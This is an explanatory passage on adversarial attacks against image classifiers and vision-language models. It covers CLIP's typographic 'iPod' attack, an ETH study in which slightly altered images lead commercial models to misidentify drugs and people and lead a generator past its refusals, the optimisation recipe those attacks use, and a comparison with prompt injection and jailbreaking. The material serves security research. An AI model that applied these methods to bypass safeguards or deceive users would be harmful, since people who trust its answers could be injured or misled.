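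Many attacks published as successes therefore broke the rule that the correct answer must stay the same. In some of them, the classifier may have labeled the altered text correctly.

### The apple labeled "iPod"

An attacker can also add visible words to a picture. OpenAI's CLIP, announced in January 2021, learned from pictures and captions on the internet. It has one network for pictures and another for text, and each turns its input into an embedding. To classify a picture, CLIP compares the picture's embedding with those of several descriptions and picks the closest description.

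Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found units in CLIP's picture network that respond both to a thing and to its written name. One responds to spiders, to Spider-Man and to the word "spider". This suggested what they called a "typographic attack". They stuck a piece of paper with the word "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. According to Gizmodo, it was more confident in this answer than it had been in the correct one. As OpenAI noted, the attacker needs only pen and paper, provided the model can read.

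To measure how often this works, Goh's team pasted a word onto 1,000 ImageNet pictures, eight times each and always in the same places.

| Text added | Label wanted | Pixels changed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

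These rates may slightly overstate the attack's success, because the model classified only 74.2% of the pictures correctly before the attack. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* compares the errors to the Stroop effect, in which people are slow to name the color of the word "green" printed in red. Unlike people, CLIP cannot take longer over the task, and it makes more mistakes instead.

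In *Pixels still beat text*, Fort (2021) tested written labels and pixel perturbations on the same pictures. A sticker with the word "bird" made CLIP classify a dog as a bird. Fort then computed a hard-to-see perturbation that made CLIP classify the dog and sticker together as a frog. Adding another sticker tended to change the answer back to the written word, and a new perturbation reversed it again.

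Stickers with the correct label raised CLIP's accuracy on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures from 87.37% to 100%, but they did not make the pictures noticeably harder to perturb. The perturbation also worked when Fort left the sticker's pixels unchanged, but it often failed when he could change only those pixels. Fort showed selected examples and gave no overall success rate, so the experiment shows that perturbations can override words but not how often they do.

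A person can read the sticker and see how it misleads the model, but can make almost no sense of the perturbation. The sticker also exploits the model's ability to read, which it needs for signs and packages. Whether CLIP was wrong about the apple is debatable, since the picture did contain the word "iPod". CLIP made far fewer of these errors when users gave it better-worded descriptions, which suggests that it had detected both the fruit and the note. Fort doubts that a sticker counts as a traditional adversarial attack. The sticker attack starts from a correctly classified picture and changes a limited area, so it belongs with the stop-sign stickers at the edge of the perturbation category.

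Later models are still vulnerable. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites the SCAM benchmark, in which typographic attacks lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) located the parts of CLIP that carry information about written text and suppressed them. This improved classification under attack by up to 46.9% and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by at most 1%. A product that has to read labels would lose some of that ability if it used this remedy.

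### Altered pictures and trusted answers

A vision-language model usually has an encoder, often CLIP or something similar, that turns a picture into embeddings, and a language model that uses them to answer questions about the picture. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) note in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* that the whole system may inherit the encoder's weaknesses.

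*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, from ETH Zurich, studies how adversarial images could affect people who trust a model's answers. The attacker publishes a slightly altered picture, and someone asks a model about it. The model's confident answer accurately reflects its reading of the picture, but the attacker chose that reading. The person takes the answer as a judgment of the picture they see.

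To make such a picture, the attacker chooses a target, either another picture or a phrase, and solves

maximize the sum of cos(f(x), f(target)) over several public encoders f, subject to ‖x − source‖∞ ≤ ε

where cos is 1 if two embeddings point the same way. The researchers used 15,000 steps of ordinary projected gradient descent on public CLIP models and relied on transfer to fool the commercial ones. They deliberately avoided any new algorithm, to show how little an attacker needs. The usual budget was 8 gray levels out of 255, but a few individual demonstrations used as little as 4 or as much as 32.

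The tests covered six models that answer in words (Llama 4 Maverick, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Grok 4.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and several image generators.

| Alteration | Pictures | Success means that the model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical photographs, toward the phrase "fake news" | 8, five tries each | Calls the event fake | 37.5% to 100% |
| One celebrity, toward another | 90 | Names the other celebrity | 22.2% to 54.4% |
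| Same | 90 | Fails to name the right one | 84.4% to 95.6% |
| Nude pictures, toward dolls or teddy bears | 100 | Agrees to make a cartoon version | 70% to 100% |
| Women, toward men | 100 | Accepts a request to remove clothing | 81% |
| Public figures, toward invented faces | 100 | Agrees to make a new picture of the person | 86% |

The ranges cover different models and, in the fourth row, the two kinds of toy as well. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted best on the historical photographs, which included the Kennedy assassination and the atomic bombings of Japan. Grok 4.2 called them fake 97.5% of the time. The results in each of the last two rows come from one image generator, which had accepted every such request for the target pictures and refused every one for the unaltered sources.

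Some of the mistakes could injure people. The researchers took a photograph of an acne drug that causes severe birth defects and altered it to resemble a prenatal supplement. Five of the six models called the drug safe during pregnancy in all five tries. Grok also recommended death cap mushrooms after the researchers altered an image of them to resemble edible ones.

In a shopping test, the models preferred a $440 watch to a $50 one, but all chose the $50 one once it resembled a Rolex. In another test, five of the six models said an article about a South Korean actor's death was about Elon Musk, even though the text named the actor.

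An attacker who completely controlled what a model perceives still could not make it say whatever they wanted. No picture would lead an honest model with access to the news to announce that a living billionaire had died today. But the attacker can show readers a headline about an unnamed billionaire's death, make the model perceive a portrait of a particular living one, and ask only "who is it?" The model would name the person in the portrait, and readers would think that person had died.

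The researchers call their success rates lower bounds, because an attacker could test many versions in private and publish one that works. But they chose most of the sources and targets by hand, and the attack might succeed less often on arbitrary pairs. The celebrity test used every pairing of ten people, and its success rates for a chosen answer were among the lowest.

With changes limited to 4 gray levels, the celebrity attacks almost never produced the chosen name. The same limit still allowed an attack that made most models respond unfavorably to an image of an Apple Watch, which had been altered to resemble a toy made of candy.

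Text in a picture makes the attack harder. Altering only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article failed with every model, so the researchers had to alter the words as well. For pictures of medicine boxes, the attack needed a budget of 32 gray levels. A long answer can also expose the attack. When Grok warned against taking the painkiller Tylenol during pregnancy, it also mentioned the acne drug it had perceived instead.

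Gilmer and colleagues had found no real product or service where an attacker needed an indistinguishable change. The ETH team argues that one now exists. Someone who looks at a picture and relies on a model's account of it would notice a conspicuous sticker, so an attacker has a reason to make a subtle change instead.

This is a good answer to the old objection, but it does not cover all the tests. Someone who wants a generator to edit a forbidden picture needs to preserve its content but can tolerate visible noise. Attentive users could also notice some of the changes at high resolution. The harms were also shown in demonstrations, and the researchers write that attacks in the wild may start to happen. They told xAI, which runs Grok, about the problem in February 2026 and received no reply.

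*One Attack to Fool Them All* shows that a better algorithm can make these attacks more effective. Earlier attacks usually matched the source to the target only in the encoders' final output. This one matches them in several late layers of both the image and text networks, and randomly switches off parts of those networks during the search so that the result depends less on the quirks of one model.

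With the same three CLIP models, an earlier method called M-Attack succeeded 36.2% of the time against ten commercial models, less than half as often as the new attack. The new attack succeeded 77.2% of the time on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1. A single altered picture led six commercial models to describe a market that was not in it, whether the researchers asked for a description or asked a specific question. More reasoning effort did not reliably protect the models and sometimes made the effect stronger.

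A newer version of a model is not necessarily safer. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports attack success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7.

### Misperception, prompt injection and jailbreaking

People often discuss these altered pictures together with prompt injection and jailbreaking, but the model fails in a different way in each case.

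| | Misperception | Prompt injection | Jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | The model mistakes what the input shows | The model obeys someone with no right to instruct it | The model does what its developer trained it to refuse |
| Usual attacker | Whoever supplied the picture | Whoever supplied a web page, file or picture | The user |
| Example | A cheap watch passes for a Rolex | Text in a picture makes an assistant send out the user's calendar | A chatbot answers a forbidden request |

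If the picture had really shown what the model perceived, recommending the watch would have been reasonable advice, so the fault lies in perception alone. In the calendar case, the image-scaling attack by Trail of Bits, the model read the hidden words correctly but should have ignored them. In a typical jailbreak, the model understands the request well enough but complies anyway.

These failures need different remedies. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help when it mistakes a dangerous drug for a vitamin, and even perfect image recognition wouldn't stop it from following instructions that a third party had placed in an image.

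A perturbation can cause any of the three failures. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes altered pictures that get around safety training and others that make an assistant use tools its user never asked for. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, perturbations with these aims transfer unreliably between models, while those that cause misperception transfer consistently because different models represent images in similar ways. A success rate for one kind of failure is therefore a poor predictor of the rate for another, even at the same ε.

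The nude pictures are a borderline case. The user gets something the developer forbids, as in a jailbreak, but the generator produces it because it mistakes the subject for a doll. The ETH team classifies the attack by this cause, but someone who classifies attacks by their result would probably call it a jailbreak.

### How surveys sort the attacks

In a March 2026 survey, Jain and colleagues sort attacks into four families by the attacker's main goal: attacks on integrity, which cause wrong answers (20 studies); attacks on safety, which include jailbreaks (21); attacks on control, which include prompt injection (14); and poisoning (11). They tabulate 65 studies and count one of them twice.

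Jain and colleagues classify "signal perturbations" as one of three subtypes of integrity attack. The other two are reusable patterns, such as patches, and attacks on the way a model combines text with pictures. But altered pictures also appear in their safety and control families, and they acknowledge that their categories overlap. Their equations treat perturbation as a technique. An attacker who wants a wrong description and one who wants forbidden content both choose a change δ within a budget ε, and differ only in what they optimize.

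*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) collects 2,521 distinct attacks from 932 papers on language model security. It sorts them with a 507-entry taxonomy, based on each attack's role in the literature, and a matrix of four targets and six kinds of defense that an attack can get past.

One well-known attack, GCG, computes a string of characters that a user adds to a forbidden request. The taxonomy puts it under "Attack Generation" because it is a method of finding attacks. The matrix puts it under safety bypass by obfuscation because the string gets past input filters. NIST's index would class it as a direct prompting attack. All three descriptions are accurate, but a count of "optimization attacks" would include GCG under the first and could easily miss it under the other two. Papers also use 29 different names for it, which adds to the confusion.

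The matrix lists safety rules, tools, private information and the availability of the service as targets. It has no row for attacks that only make a model misidentify what a picture shows. The taxonomy groups 126 different attacks under a single entry for adversarial perturbations on images. The counts are approximate because a language model did most of the sorting. A human check of 200 of its decisions found 92% correct, and a second model chose the same cell of the matrix 80.5% of the time.

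Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, sort attacks that involve diffusion models by technique. They distinguish six roles the model can play, from creating the adversarial input to being the target. Their scheme brings together work on text, image classifiers and vision-language models that separate groups of researchers had described in different terms. It also reveals a gap, because only four of the papers they found use diffusion to attack text or language models. The scheme does not directly indicate how an attack would affect people.

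Sorting attacks by goal is useful to developers. A faint change to a picture and a plainly written note can both make an assistant leak a user's calendar, and restricting the assistant's permissions would limit the damage from either. Sorting by goal also makes it easier to include text attacks, since it doesn't require a norm to measure how much a sentence has changed.

Sorting attacks by goal leaves the budget out of the definition. A success rate at 8 gray levels is hard to compare with one at 32, and a family that also contains typed requests has no common scale for comparison. Sorting by goal also separates attacks with a common cause. An encoder that withstood changes of 8 gray levels would block some attacks in the integrity, safety and control families, but a developer who read the survey one family at a time could easily miss that.
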